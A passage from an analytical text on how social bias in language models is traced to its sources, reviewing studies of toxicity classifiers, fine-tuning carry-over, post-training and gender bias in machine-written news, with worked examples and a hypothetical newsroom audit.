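None of the experiments above tested journalists, who may be better than students at spotting a loaded phrase. But journalists work to deadlines and may give a headline only a few seconds of attention. A policy that names social bias, specifies what to count and assigns someone to count it would be more useful than a general promise of human review.

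### When published output becomes training text

Articles on the web can end up in the training text of later models. Suresh and Guttag point out that the pipeline is a cycle, because decisions influenced by a model change the world from which developers next collect data. In their example, a factory monitors one group of workers more closely and so records more of their mistakes, which then seem to justify monitoring them even more.

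With generated text, the effect depends on how much of the new training text comes from a model. Suppose human writers use "he" for 60% of doctors, and each model learns the share in its training text exactly. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities, so each model writes "he" more often than its training text does. The table shows the share of "he" in the training text after each round.

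| Machine-written share of the text | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| 33% | 63% | 65% | 66% | 67% |
| 50% | 65% | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| 100% | 69% | 84% | 96% | 100% |

New human writing keeps the bias from growing without limit. The loop adds about three percentage points when 20% of the text is machine-written, and 15 when 50% is. If the model chose pronouns at random in the proportions it learned, like the steadier labeller in *Data Feedback Loops*, the share would stay at 60% in every row.

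Machine-written text can make up a larger share of the training text than of the web. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between items described by a person and items described by a model. When GPT-4 wrote the machine descriptions, the models chose the machine-described item 89% of the time for products, 78% for scientific papers and 70% for films. Human judges, of whom there were only 13, chose it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time. If the models that developers use to select web pages have a similar preference, they will let in more machine-written text. Suppose 20% of pages are machine-written, and a filter accepts 60% of those but only 30% of human-written ones. A third of the selected pages will then be machine-written, which moves the example from the first row of the table to the second.

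The table also depends on the assumption that human writing stays the same, which Hossain and colleagues' results give reason to doubt. Their students wrote the final text themselves, but a biased assistant still influenced it. If many people write with such help, text that a developer counts as human will shift in the same direction as the model's.

When a model's output becomes training text for the next model, corrections to that output can be passed on too. Suppose human writing refers to 60% of doctors as "he". If half the training text is machine-written, and editors bring the pronouns for doctors in that half to an even split before publication, the next model will learn from text in which 55% of doctors are "he".

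## Telling one source from another by experiment

A biased output does not reveal its source. To find the source, an investigator has to change one stage of the pipeline, keep the rest the same and measure the gap between groups again. Dodge and colleagues did this when they rebuilt C4 without its blocklist, and Hossain and colleagues did it when they changed only the system prompt.

An investigator can easily change more than one thing at once without noticing. For example, a developer who corrects the training labels may also correct the test labels, and then the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Training also depends on a random seed, a number that sets, for example, the order of the training texts, so two runs on identical data can produce different gaps between groups. An investigator who trains each version only once may mistake a chance difference for evidence of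 a source of bias.

### When two faults occur together

Suppose that the council's training data contain too few requests from dialect writers, and that staff marked some of those writers' urgent requests as routine. To separate the effects of these two faults, the council trains four classifiers of the same design and tests them all on the same requests, whose labels dialect speakers have checked. The invented figures show how many percentage points higher the error rate is for dialect writers than for everyone else.

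| | Sound labels | Biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Representative sample** | 2 | 7 |
| **Too few dialect requests** | 6 | 15 |

The poor sample alone adds 4 points to the gap, and the biased labels alone add 5. If the effects simply added up, the gap with both faults would be 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 points. The actual gap is 15, and statisticians call the extra 4 points an interaction. It could arise because a large sample with some wrong labels still contains plenty of right ones, and a model can still learn something from a small sample with right labels, but a small sample with wrong labels leaves it very little to learn from.

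The percentage of the gap attributed to the labels depends on which repair the council makes first. If it corrects the labels first, the gap falls from 15 to 6, and the labels seem responsible for 9 of the 13 points that the two repairs can remove, or 69%. If it improves the sample first, the gap falls to 7, and correcting the labels then removes only 5 more points, or 38%. Averaging the two orders gives 54%, but this splits evenly the 4 points that either repair can remove, and an even split doesn't follow from the table.

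The council can decide what to do without a percentage. Correcting only the labels would leave a gap of 6 points, and improving only the sample would leave 7, so if the council can afford only one repair, the cheaper one may well be the better choice. The 2 points that remain after both repairs must have some other source.

Each additional suspected source doubles the number of classifiers to train, so five sources would require 32 classifiers, or 96 with three runs of each. The interaction is also harder to measure than a single gap because it combines four gaps. If each gap typically varies by 1 point from run to run, the interaction varies by about 2 points when the council trains each classifier once, so the 4-point interaction could be due to chance. With three runs of each, the variation falls to about 1.2 points.

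### A ranking of sources in toxicity detection

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, used Shah and colleagues' categories to work out which source of bias matters most when a program detects toxic comments. They took about 400,000 online comments that came labelled for whether they were toxic and which group they were about. They then fine-tuned three older pretrained models, ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, (trained them further for this one task) on 40% of the comments.

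For gender, race and religion, they measured three gaps between comments about marginalised groups and comments about others:

- the gap in the share of harmless comments that the model wrongly flagged
- the gap in the share of toxic comments that it caught
- the gap in how reliably it scored toxic comments above harmless ones

They also gave each attribute a score for three sources of bias. For stereotypes from pretraining, which they call representation bias, they used the CrowS-Pairs benchmark. For selection bias they used the difference between groups in the share of toxic comments, and for overamplification the difference in the number of comments. They then checked whether attributes with higher bias scores also had larger gaps. These are the correlations for harmless comments wrongly flagged:

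| Source | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes from pretraining | 0.466 | −0.536 | 0.972 |
| "Selection bias" | 0.984 | −0.037 | 0.809 |
| "Overamplification" | 0.988 | −0.011 | 0.794 |

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis conclude that overamplification has the most influence. That ranking looks less secure in a later version of their study, which added stereotype scores to the comparison and left the other correlations unchanged. Overamplification has the highest correlation in five of the nine comparisons (three models and three gaps), though in one of the five, for BERT, that correlation is −0.011. Stereotypes have the highest correlation in the other four, including all three for the gap in the share of toxic comments caught.

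Each correlation also rests on only three points, one each for gender, race and religion. Three unrelated pairs of numbers will produce a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 more than a quarter of the time. With three points, a correlation must be stronger than 0.997 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Only one of the 27 is, the 0.999 between ALBERT's stereotype scores and its gap in toxic comments caught, and chance alone would produce about that many. In *Thesis Distillation*, a summary of the doctoral research that includes this work, Elsafoury (2023) acknowledges that most of the correlations are not statistically significant and suggests testing for causes instead.

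Even with more data points, this method could not have separated selection bias from overamplification. Their scores rise almost in step from gender to race to religion, so the correlations for the two differ by less than 0.03 in all nine comparisons.

The study's measures also don't match their names. Shah and colleagues define overamplification as a difference between a model's predictions and its labels. A count of training comments can't measure that, because it describes the sample before the model has made any predictions. (The study also reports the same count difference, 5,795, for gender and race but gives them scores of 0.94 and 0.97, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.) A group's share of toxic comments doesn't measure selection bias in Shah and colleagues' sense either, because it leaves out who wrote the comments.

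Label bias is missing from the ranking because the data set has no information about its annotators, but it may have affected the results. Annotators had labelled 27% of the original test comments about Black people as toxic, compared with 20% of those about white people and 7% of those about Asian people. People may have written more abuse about Black people, or annotators may have been quicker to call a comment toxic when it mentioned race and the police. In the second case, some of the bias counted as selection bias is label bias.

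### What the repairs add

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis also tried to remove each source of bias and measured the gaps again, across nine combinations of model and attribute. This is better evidence than a correlation because it tests whether acting on a source changes the gaps.

| Repair | Source it was meant to remove | Combinations in which all three gaps shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract stereotyped directions from the pretrained model | Stereotypes from pretraining | 1 of 9 |
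| Add artificial toxic comments until about half of each group's comments are toxic | Selection bias | 2 of 9 |
| Copy each comment with the group swapped | Overamplification | 6 of 9 |

Swapping produced some large improvements. The share of toxic comments that RoBERTa caught differed between religions by 16 percentage points before swapping and by 0.3 points after, and the model became slightly better at detecting toxicity overall.

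Swapping works well here, but it's hard to say which source of bias it removed. It gave the groups equal numbers of comments and equal shares of toxic ones, so by the study's own measures it corrected two sources at once. It also increased the training set from roughly 160,000 comments to 382,212. A cleaner experiment would equalise the number of comments per group while keeping each group's toxic share and the size of the training set unchanged.

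The test may also have favoured this repair, because Elsafoury and Katsigiannis built their test set by swapping groups in the same way. Elsafoury acknowledges that this may be why swapped training data did best. Before any repair, RoBERTa's gap in the share of toxic comments it caught was 12.7 points for race and 3.0 for religion on the original test comments, but 1.1 and 16.0 on the swapped ones. The choice of test would therefore have changed which bias an investigator considered worst.

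A fourth repair subtracted the stereotyped directions after fine-tuning. It brought most of the gaps close to zero, but only because the models could no longer tell toxic comments from harmless ones much better than chance. Most gave nearly every comment the same label, which makes the results similar for all groups. Anyone who tests a source by removing it therefore has to report accuracy along with the gap.

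### Whether bias carries over from a pretrained model

Many organisations fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained, and they need to know whether they inherit its stereotypes. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this by changing RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. In some versions they subtracted stereotyped directions, in others they added random noise, and in the most drastic they started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. They fine-tuned these versions for two tasks, naming a person's occupation from an online biography without pronouns and flagging toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

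The changes made little difference to gender bias in the finished occupation classifier. With the ordinary model, it recognised surgeons more often when their original biographies used "he" than when they used "she". After the stereotypes were reduced, it was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise the surgeons described as "he" as those described as "she". The version without pretraining favoured men and women in nearly the same occupations as the ordinary one (a correlation of 0.93 across 28 occupations), although its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%. It was trained only on the biographies, so it must have learned the pattern from them.

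A statistical analysis supported the same conclusion. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success with women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A reduction in the pretrained model's bias as large as the one the treatment produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative success.

Steed and colleagues tried the obvious repair to the fine-tuning data, balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but the pattern of bias hardly changed (0.94). They suggest that this altered the counts but not the wording. A balanced set of nurses' biographies can still describe the women and the men in different terms.

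In the toxicity task, they also deleted every training comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim". The table shows how closely each classifier's pattern of false alarms across these terms matched the ordinary classifier's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Comments with identity terms kept | All such comments deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained** | 1 | 0.93 |
| **Not pretrained** | 0.64 | 0.09 |

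Here the effects of the two sources overlap, whereas in the council's example the sources made each other worse. Deleting the comments did little when the model was pretrained, and skipping pretraining left much of the pattern in place when the comments remained. The pattern disappeared only when both sources were removed. An investigator who removed each source separately could have wrongly concluded that neither contributed. Steed and colleagues found that the pretrained classifier classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and they suspect that it had learned this from insults on the web.

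These correlations show which terms have the largest gaps, so they would not change if a repair shrank every gap by the same proportion. They also come from one model and two classification tasks in English. But they are good evidence that a developer can't rely on repairing only the pretrained model or only the fine-tuning data.

### Why other studies found more carry-over

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports more encouraging results for early repairs. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks with an added objective that penalised bias. They then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on a new task without further measures against bias. They report that the reduction in bias can carry over, in tests that included toxicity detection and predicting occupations from biographies.

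Steed and colleagues see no conflict with their own findings, since the successful repair was a round of fine-tuning. Subtracting a direction is a much weaker change than fine-tuning. Gonen and Goldberg found that it left most of the stereotypes in word vectors recoverable, and the same may be true of RoBERTa. An early repair that has no effect on the finished system may have been too weak to remove the source it was meant to test. The version without pretraining doesn't have this problem, so it is the best evidence in the study by Steed and colleagues.

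Political bias also seems to carry over. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) measured the political leanings of pretrained models on social and economic questions, then trained detectors of hate speech and misinformation on top of politically biased models. They found that the leanings reinforced the polarisation in the pretraining text and affected how fairly the detectors worked. An organisation that chooses a pretrained model only for its accuracy may therefore also affect whose complaints of hate speech its detector recognises.

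Carry-over is easier to see when a system writes text. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) traced associations between names and nationalities from pretraining to summarisation. The bias appeared as hallucinations, statements in a summary that the original text does not support. Suppose an article about a violinist never mentions her nationality and the summary calls her Korean. That word can't have come from the article, and if changing only her name changes the nationality, the name must have triggered it.

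The bias could still come from either the pretraining text or the summaries used for fine-tuning. Ladhak and colleagues therefore measured the pretrained models and also compared several ways of building the summariser. Summarisers may also inherit more bias from pretraining than classifiers do. An occupation classifier has only 28 possible answers and sees many examples of each during fine-tuning. A summariser can write any word about any name, and most of those names will never appear in its fine-tuning data.

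### Swapping the post-training data

To compare pretraining with post-training as sources of bias, an investigator can train each of two base models on each of two sets of instructions. If the bias varies with the instructions, they are the more likely source, and if it varies with the base model, the cause lies in that model.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, finetuned two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets. Tulu-2, from OLMo's post-training, consists largely of conversations, and Flan, from T5's, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each combination three times with different seeds and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. For example, they asked how much of a budget to allocate, with and without first mentioning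 74%, to see whether an irrelevant number changed the answer. Only a few of the tests, such as one for stereotyping, concern social groups.

Comparing a model before and after post-training isn't enough to identify the source of a bias. In one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero. After their original post-training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. The base models differed in how they responded to training, although testing them alone did not reveal this. Someone who saw only the scores before and after the original post-training would have blamed the instructions.

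The same was true across all 32 biases. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models once by base model and once by instructions, and measured how well each grouping matched the bias scores. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instructions scored 0.028, hardly better than random groups at 0.014. The base model mattered more, but 0.104 is low, so models with the same base still differed a good deal. A more detailed comparison, using separate scores for each scenario, also found that the instructions had a statistically significant effect.

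Some of the remaining variation was due to chance. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another a much higher one, with the same model and instructions. Averages over three seeds correlated at only 0.49 with the scores of the original OLMo assistant and 0.59 with those of the original T5 assistant. Part of that mismatch may come from training only a small set of added weights and from cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

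The result seems to contradict Steed and colleagues, who traced most of the bias in their classifiers to the later training, but the two studies used different kinds of later training. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on biographies labelled with occupations and tested it on the same task. Itzhak and colleagues used Tulu-2 and Flan, which train a model to follow instructions in general and probably contain little about the particular judgements being tested. A base model's biases may persist most when the later training contains little that bears on them. If so, the council should check its own labels first when it fine-tunes a classifier, and compare several suppliers' base models first when it buys a general assistant.

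The swap can't show which property of a base model shapes its biases. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and pretraining text, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had post-trained. Those two models are much closer in design, which makes the pretraining text a more likely explanation, but their developers have not published it. Settling the question would require pretraining two models of identical design on different text, then fine-tuning both on the same instructions. Itzhak and colleagues considered this and rejected it as too costly.

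## Finding and tracing social bias in news written by language models

News archives pair each headline with a human-written article, so researchers can have a model write an article from the same headline and compare it with the original. The comparison measures how much the two articles differ, but it does not show whether the difference is a social bias or what caused it.

### Seven models and 8,629 headlines

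Fang, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Bias of AI-generated content*, collected 4,860 articles from *The New York Times* and 3,769 from Reuters, all published between December 2022 and April 2023. They chose recent articles so that the models would not have seen them in training. Seven models then wrote articles from the headlines. The models, from 2019 to 2023, are long out of date, but later papers still cite the results, so it matters which conclusions those results can support.

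For the word-level test, the researchers counted 20 female words, such as "she" and "mother", and their 20 male counterparts. The score for a pair of articles is the distance between their female shares:

W = |f<sub>copy</sub> − f<sub>original</sub>|

If 6 of 10 gendered words are female in the original article and 4 of 10 are female in the model's version, then W = |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.20. With three racial groups, W is the largest of the three differences. Fang and colleagues dropped any pair in which either article had no words of the relevant kind, which left 3,594 pairs for the gender comparison with ChatGPT.

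They also reported what they called "female prejudice", the share of articles in which the model used a lower proportion of female words than the journalist had. They calculated this only where the journalist's article contained female words.

| Model | Gender distance | Race distance | Lower female share than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 0.241 | 0.374 | 73.9% |
| GPT-2 | 0.320 | 0.403 | 69.2% |
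| GPT-3 curie | 0.186 | 0.266 | 56.0% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 0.169 | 0.244 | 56.1% |
| ChatGPT | 0.154 | 0.233 | 56.6% |
| Cohere | 0.197 | 0.267 | 59.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.230 | 0.291 | 62.3% |

For race, they counted "white", "black" and "Asian" in phrases such as "black teacher", and added 27,453 names of people whose race they looked up on Wikipedia. "Donald Trump" therefore counts as a White-related word, and the results depend heavily on which well-known people a model mentions. All seven models used a larger share of White-related words than the journalists and a smaller share of Black-related ones. Grover's White share was 20.1 points higher and its Black share 11.7 points lower. For the other six, the White share was 2.4 to 4.7 points higher and the Black share 1.9 to 4.1 points lower. Only Grover and GPT-2 had a significantly lower share of Asian-related words.

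A program scored the tone of each sentence from −1 to 1, and the researchers compared sentences about the same group in the two articles. The average gap for gender was between 0.14 and 0.17. Fang and colleagues conclude that the "female prejudice" articles were considerably more negative about women than the originals. But that label covers only articles in which the tone about women had worsened, and for six of the seven models these were fewer than half of the articles compared (39.5% for ChatGPT). The share of articles with a worse tone about Black people was below half for every model, so the tone scores do not show a general shift against either group.

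At the document level, the researchers used a program to sort text into 250 topics, and linked some of them to men or women according to whose sentences used them unusually often. The average distance in the share of female topics ranged from 0.237 for GPT-3 davinci to 0.291 for GPT-2. For race, the average distance ranged from 0.28 for Cohere to 0.54 for GPT-2.

In a last test, the prompt asked each model to write as a journalist who believed in androcentrism, a male-centred view of the world. ChatGPT refused 89% of these requests, and the other models refused none. Of the articles ChatGPT did write, 60.0% gave less space to female topics than the original, compared with 25.9% under the ordinary prompt. Fang and colleagues warn that a malicious user who gets past the refusals can obtain very biased text. That may well be right, but the 60.0% comes from about a tenth of the headlines and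 the 25.9% from a much wider set. If requests about sport, for example, got through more often than requests about health, the subjects would explain part of the increase. A fairer comparison would use ChatGPT's ordinary articles on the same headlines.

### What the word scores can show

The distance measures the size of a shift but not its direction, so a model that raises the female share from 0.4 to 0.6 gets the same score as one that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4. In the race results, ChatGPT's average distance was 23 points, but its average change in the Black share was only 1.9 points, because large shifts in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

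Fang and colleagues do not give an average change for gender, but it follows from their other figures. For ChatGPT:

- Total movement: 3,594 pairs × 15.36 points = about 55,200 points
- Falls in the female share: 1,158 articles × 24.50 points = about 28,400 points
- Rises, which must make up the rest: about 26,800 points

The net fall is about 1,500 points over 3,594 pairs, or 0.4 points per article, which chance could easily produce. The same calculation gives a fall of 7.3 points for Grover, a rise of 1.2 for GPT-3 curie, and falls of 1.0 or less for the other four. Only Grover clearly used a smaller share of female words than the journalists did.

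Regression to the mean probably explains why more than half the articles from every model showed "female prejudice": cases picked for a high value tend to have a lower one when measured again. For example, suppose half of 100 originals have 60% female words and half have none, and a model ignores the headlines and writes articles with the same split at random. Of the 50 originals with female words, 25 get a version without any, so the model shows "female prejudice" in half the cases, with an average fall of 60 points. Another 25 articles go from none to 60%, but the rate leaves them out because their originals had no female words. The overall female share is 30% in both sets.

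The real rate could be affected in the same way. About 57% of the originals in ChatGPT's pairs contained female words. If a model had drawn each article's female share at random from the shares in the originals, up to about 72% of its articles would have counted as prejudiced. ChatGPT's rate of 56.6% is well below that, so it isn't evidence of bias against women.

The distances also include noise. The originals averaged 675 words, ChatGPT's articles 292 and LLaMA's 208. A short article may have only three gendered words, and changing one of them moves its female share by 33 percentage points. Even two journalists writing from the same headline would produce different shares. Without knowing how much they would differ, it is unclear how much of ChatGPT's distance of 0.154 is unusual. Comparing Reuters and *New York Times* reports of the same events would be one way to find out.

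### Human news as the ideal

Fang and colleagues use the original articles as the ideal distribution. This is better than expecting an even split in every article, since a report on a men's football final will contain mostly male words. They chose the two outlets for their reputation for being accurate and unbiased, but acknowledge that both still cover men more. They test how a model presents a story once a journalist has chosen the headline, but not which stories get written.

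News written by people can also be badly skewed when judged by other standards. *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News* (2026) measures the share of quotations in Canadian news that come from women, and cites evidence that the inequality varies with the part of the world an article covers. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) found that 62% of the gendered words in a widely used collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles were male, compared with 74% in a BBC collection.

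Steen and Markert also show that the choice of ideal can reverse a conclusion about bias. They built four simple summarisers with known behaviour. One picked three sentences at random, and one took the first three. A third kept six sentences from each sports article but one from each family article, without looking at gender. The fourth was deliberately sexist and chose the sentences with the most male words in sports articles and the most female words in family articles. The table shows how far the summaries' gender split was from each ideal for the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

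| Summariser | Ideal: even split | Ideal: the articles' own split |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| First three sentences | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| More sport, less family | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Deliberately sexist | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The sexist program looks almost perfect when judged against an even split between men and women, because the women it added to family stories offset the men it added to sports stories. The articles' own split is a better standard here, but the program that only prefers sport still scores worse against it than the sexist program does. Anyone comparing generated news with an archive therefore has to score each subject separately, or a change in the mix of subjects will look like a change in the treatment of women.

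### Other comparisons with human news

Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, compared the ratio of male to female pronouns, a measure that does show the direction of bias. They had six base models continue *New York Times* articles from the headline and first three words. The journalists had used 1.71 male pronouns for every female one. Falcon 7B used 1.64, Mistral 7B used 1.74, and four sizes of LLaMA used between 1.86 and 1.89. The paper reports an increase of around 15% for LLaMA, but the printed ratios give only 9% to 11%. The male share of gendered pronouns was about two percentage points higher in all four LLaMA models than in the journalists' articles.

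The cause is uncertain. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues point out that the models may have used "he" more often for people in general, which would raise the ratio without adding any men to the stories. They also generated the text at a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates any existing imbalance. If a model chose each pronoun independently, that setting alone would raise a ratio of 1.71 to about 2.15. The headline usually determines whom a story is about, so the real effect must be much smaller, but it could still account for the difference.

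In *Algorithmic Bias or Algorithmic Reconstruction?*, Nah, Luo and colleagues (2024) reached the milder conclusion that machine news is not necessarily more biased than human news. They trained GPT-2 further on CNN and Fox News transcripts about abortion and immigration, and had it write about each subject from a one-word prompt. Three graduate students marked whether each text was biased against women or immigrants, and a program counted words for ethnic groups and nationalities.

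| | CNN, human | CNN, GPT-2 | Fox News, human | Fox News, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion texts biased against women | 17% | 19% | 14% | 13% |
| Immigration texts biased against immigrants | 24% | 17% | 33% | 23% |
| White-related share of ethnic words | 38.5% | 74.6% | 36.6% | 68.9% |

Nah and colleagues report that no difference in the first two rows is statistically significant. That is surprising for the immigration texts, because a gap between 24% and 17% would normally be significant with 500 texts in each group. If the gap is real, GPT-2 at first seems less biased than the journalists.

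However, the human transcripts were much longer. On immigration, CNN's averaged 2,561 words after cleaning, and GPT-2's averaged 521. A longer text has more chances to include something biased. If biased passages turned up at random, on average once in 10,000 words, about 23% of the CNN transcripts would contain at least one, compared with 5% of the GPT-2 texts. GPT-2's 17% would then suggest more bias per word than CNN's 24%. For a fair comparison, the students would have to mark passages of equal length.

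The largest change is in the last row of the table. GPT-2 nearly doubled the White-related share of ethnic words, while Asian-related words fell to just over 1%. Nah and colleagues observe that the model kept to the most common themes of the transcripts and dropped rarer ones. The training may explain this, but so may the way they generated the text. The program drew each next word from only the five most likely candidates, which makes it hard for a rarely mentioned group to appear. Generating the texts again with a higher limit would distinguish between the two explanations.

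This study and that of Fang and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. This study uses readers' judgments of whether a text is hostile to a group, while Fang and colleagues measure how often words for a group appear. A news story can leave a group out without saying anything hostile about it.

### When the model has the whole article

A model given only a headline has to make up nearly everything else in the article. Most newsroom tasks provide more information. A summariser, for example, has the full article, so it has fewer gaps to fill with its own associations.

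To test summarisers for gender bias, Steen and Markert took 683 news articles and made 20 versions of each. They changed first names, pronouns and titles so that, as nearly as possible, half the people in each version were men and half were women. The same person was a man in some versions and a woman in others. If a summariser mentioned men more often than women, the original journalist's choices could not be the reason.

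The seven summarisers the researchers tested, including three sizes of Llama 2, showed almost no such preference. The odds of being mentioned differed between men and women by 4% at most, roughly the difference between a 33% and a 34% chance. To check that the test could detect a preference, the researchers told one model to focus on the women in the text, and the odds then differed by 71%.

Gender bias did appear when summaries named people who were not in the article. Between 81% and 94% of the added people whose gender the researchers could identify were men. One version of Llama 2 added 545 men and 35 women. Many were politicians of the period, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, and sometimes the model restored a name that the researchers had replaced. Like the invented nationalities that Ladhak and colleagues studied, these additions suggest that the pretraining text is a source of the bias.

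One summariser trained on BBC articles called people the "first woman" or "first female" to hold a post 23 times, but wrote "first man" only once and never wrote "first male". An editor might read such a phrase as a compliment and leave it in, even though it is false.

Steen and Markert warn that longer or more complicated material may allow more bias in the choice of people. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) studied one such case, debates with many speakers. They measured separately whether a summary left speakers out and whether it misrepresented them. Models favoured some speakers based on speaking order, but did so significantly less when they extracted points first and then combined them. This effect could become a social bias if, for example, party leaders speak first and most of them are men.

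### Whether post-training helps

Fang and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's low bias scores to human feedback. They say that ChatGPT and GPT-3 davinci have the same design and size and differ in human feedback. But OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its later GPT-3.5 series, so the two also differ in their earlier training. ChatGPT had also been trained to follow instructions, and the prompt was an instruction to write an article. A base model may produce text that drifts off the headline's topic, which would increase the article's distance from the original without any prejudice about gender.

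ChatGPT does not consistently score better either. Its lead on gendered words is small (0.154 against 0.169), and davinci did slightly better at the document level on both gender and race.

*Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (Trhlik and Stenetorp, 2024) offers a closer comparison, though of political rather than social bias. Trhlik and Stenetorp selected 2,100 human-written articles, 300 in each of seven subject areas, including politics, sport and religion. Each of nine models wrote a neutral, a left-wing and a right-wing article from a summary of each original, for a total of 56,700 generated articles. For three model families, Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2, they tested both the base model and a version its developer had trained to follow instructions.

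Trained classifiers estimated the probability that each article was right-wing and the probability that it was left-wing. An article's political leaning score is the first probability minus the second, and the shift is the model article's score minus the score of the human-written original. For example, a model article that scores −0.3 when the original scored 0.1 has shifted 0.4 to the left. Articles from most instruction-trained models shifted clearly to the left, even when the models were asked for a neutral article, while those from base models stayed closer to the journalists' articles. A second test, with language models as judges, gave broadly the same result.

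This suggests that post-training introduced much of the slant, since the two versions of each model share the same pretraining. But the prompts also differed, with the instruction-trained models receiving a request and the base models an opening to continue. Running both versions on the same opening would remove that difference. Gemma's instruction-trained version stayed close to neutral whatever the prompt asked for, so the effect probably depends on what a developer includes in post-training.

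Political slant does not reliably show how a model treats social groups. For example, a model could write a left-leaning article about equal pay and still quote only men.

### Tests of newer models

Much of the recent work on news still concerns politics. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT write neutral summaries of 1,018 reports on political events, and measured whether the summaries were more similar to left-wing or right-wing coverage of the same events. Most were about equally similar to both. Gemini's summaries were slightly closer to right-wing coverage and GPT's to left-wing coverage, but the difference between them was only 0.005 on the similarity scale.

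*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tests 13 models on summarising several news sources with different political views. Medium-sized models often did better than larger ones on five measures of fairness. In the study by Fang and colleagues, bias generally fell as the GPT models grew, but that trend is based on a few early models, so a newsroom should not rely on it when choosing a model now.

For gender, the closest recent evidence comes from other kinds of media. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026) compares eight models with surveys in four countries about which jobs and household roles people associate with men and women. When asked directly, the models broadly matched the local survey. When asked to generate media with a main character in the same role, they shifted towards men by about half a step on the survey's scale. The result was close to the 75% male share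 other researchers have counted in films and television.

A newsroom therefore can't learn much about a model's articles by asking it who usually runs companies. The match with film and television also fits the idea that models learn a genre's conventions from their training text, but doesn't prove it.

Current models also differ in gender bias, so a newsroom has to test the one it uses. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports a significant gap between the female and male scores on one index for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for Llama 4 Scout or Grok 4.1 Fast.

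### Tracing missing women in business stories

A hypothetical business news site has a model write 400 background stories from headlines such as "Small banks brace for higher interest rates". The headlines seldom name anyone, so the model chooses which executives and analysts to mention. Women make up 19% of the people in these stories as published, but 30% of those in the site's human-written stories.

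The site counts each person once per story, so one long profile full of "she" can't hide nine stories about men. It also keeps the direction of the difference and includes every story, to avoid the problems with distances and "female prejudice" rates. For now, it uses its own 30% as the ideal.

It then makes five comparisons, changing one thing at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Comparison | Women's share | A fall points to | Remedy |
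|---|---|---|---|
| All human stories → human stories on the subjects given to the model | 30% → 27% | Headlines | Change which stories the model gets, or reword the headlines |
| Those human stories → the base model's stories | 27% → 24% | Pretraining text | Supply names, or choose another base model |
| Base model → post-trained model | 24% → 24% | Post-training | Choose another post-trained version, or ask the developer to correct the feedback |
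| Temperature 1 → temperature 0.5 | 24% → 20% | Word choice settings | Raise the temperature, or supply names |
| Drafts → published stories | 20% → 19% | Editors | Count whom the editors cut |

The site assigns banking and merger stories to the model and retail and health stories to its reporters. The reporters also name fewer women when they write about banking, so 3 points of the gap would remain even if the site stopped using the model. To test separately whether a headline's wording affects whom the model mentions, the site can run a paired test with the headlines "Businessmen brace for higher rates" and "Business owners brace for higher rates" and compare the people mentioned in each story.

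**Pretraining text.** The base model names fewer women than reporters do on the same subjects. But reporters make phone calls, so they may have found women whom the model could not have learned about from any pretraining text. Giving the model the names from the reporters' notes would show how much of the 3-point difference this explains.

If the developer has published the pretraining text, someone can also count the people in its business articles. If 24% are women, the same share as in the model's articles, the model is reproducing its text, and the cause is probably historical bias or selection bias. If 28% are women, the model is exaggerating the difference, which is overamplification. The site can't change the pretraining text, but the developer can, and would need to know whether to change the text or the training.

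**Post-training.** The base and post-trained versions must receive the same opening text at the same temperature, and the site should run each several times. Here the share of women named is the same in both, which rules out a large overall effect of post-training on these stories. With a closed commercial model, the site can't run the base version, so it would have to treat pretraining and post-training as one source and compare suppliers instead.

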